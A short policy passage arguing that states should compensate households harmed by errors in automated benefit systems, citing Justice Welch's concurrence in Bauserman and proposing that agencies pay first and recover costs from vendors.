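States can reduce the uncertainty without leaving households to bear the cost. In her concurrence in *Bauserman*, Justice Elizabeth Welch noted that a legislature can manage the state's exposure by providing an adequate remedy itself. Such a remedy could include restoring benefits, searching for everyone affected and paying fixed compensation for common losses such as late fees. An agency could estimate the cost before launch and budget for it.

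The agency should pay the household first and then recover what it can from the vendor. A household shouldn't have to work out which company misread its pay stub before anyone reimburses its late rent charge. Officials should pay personally only if they knowingly broke the law.
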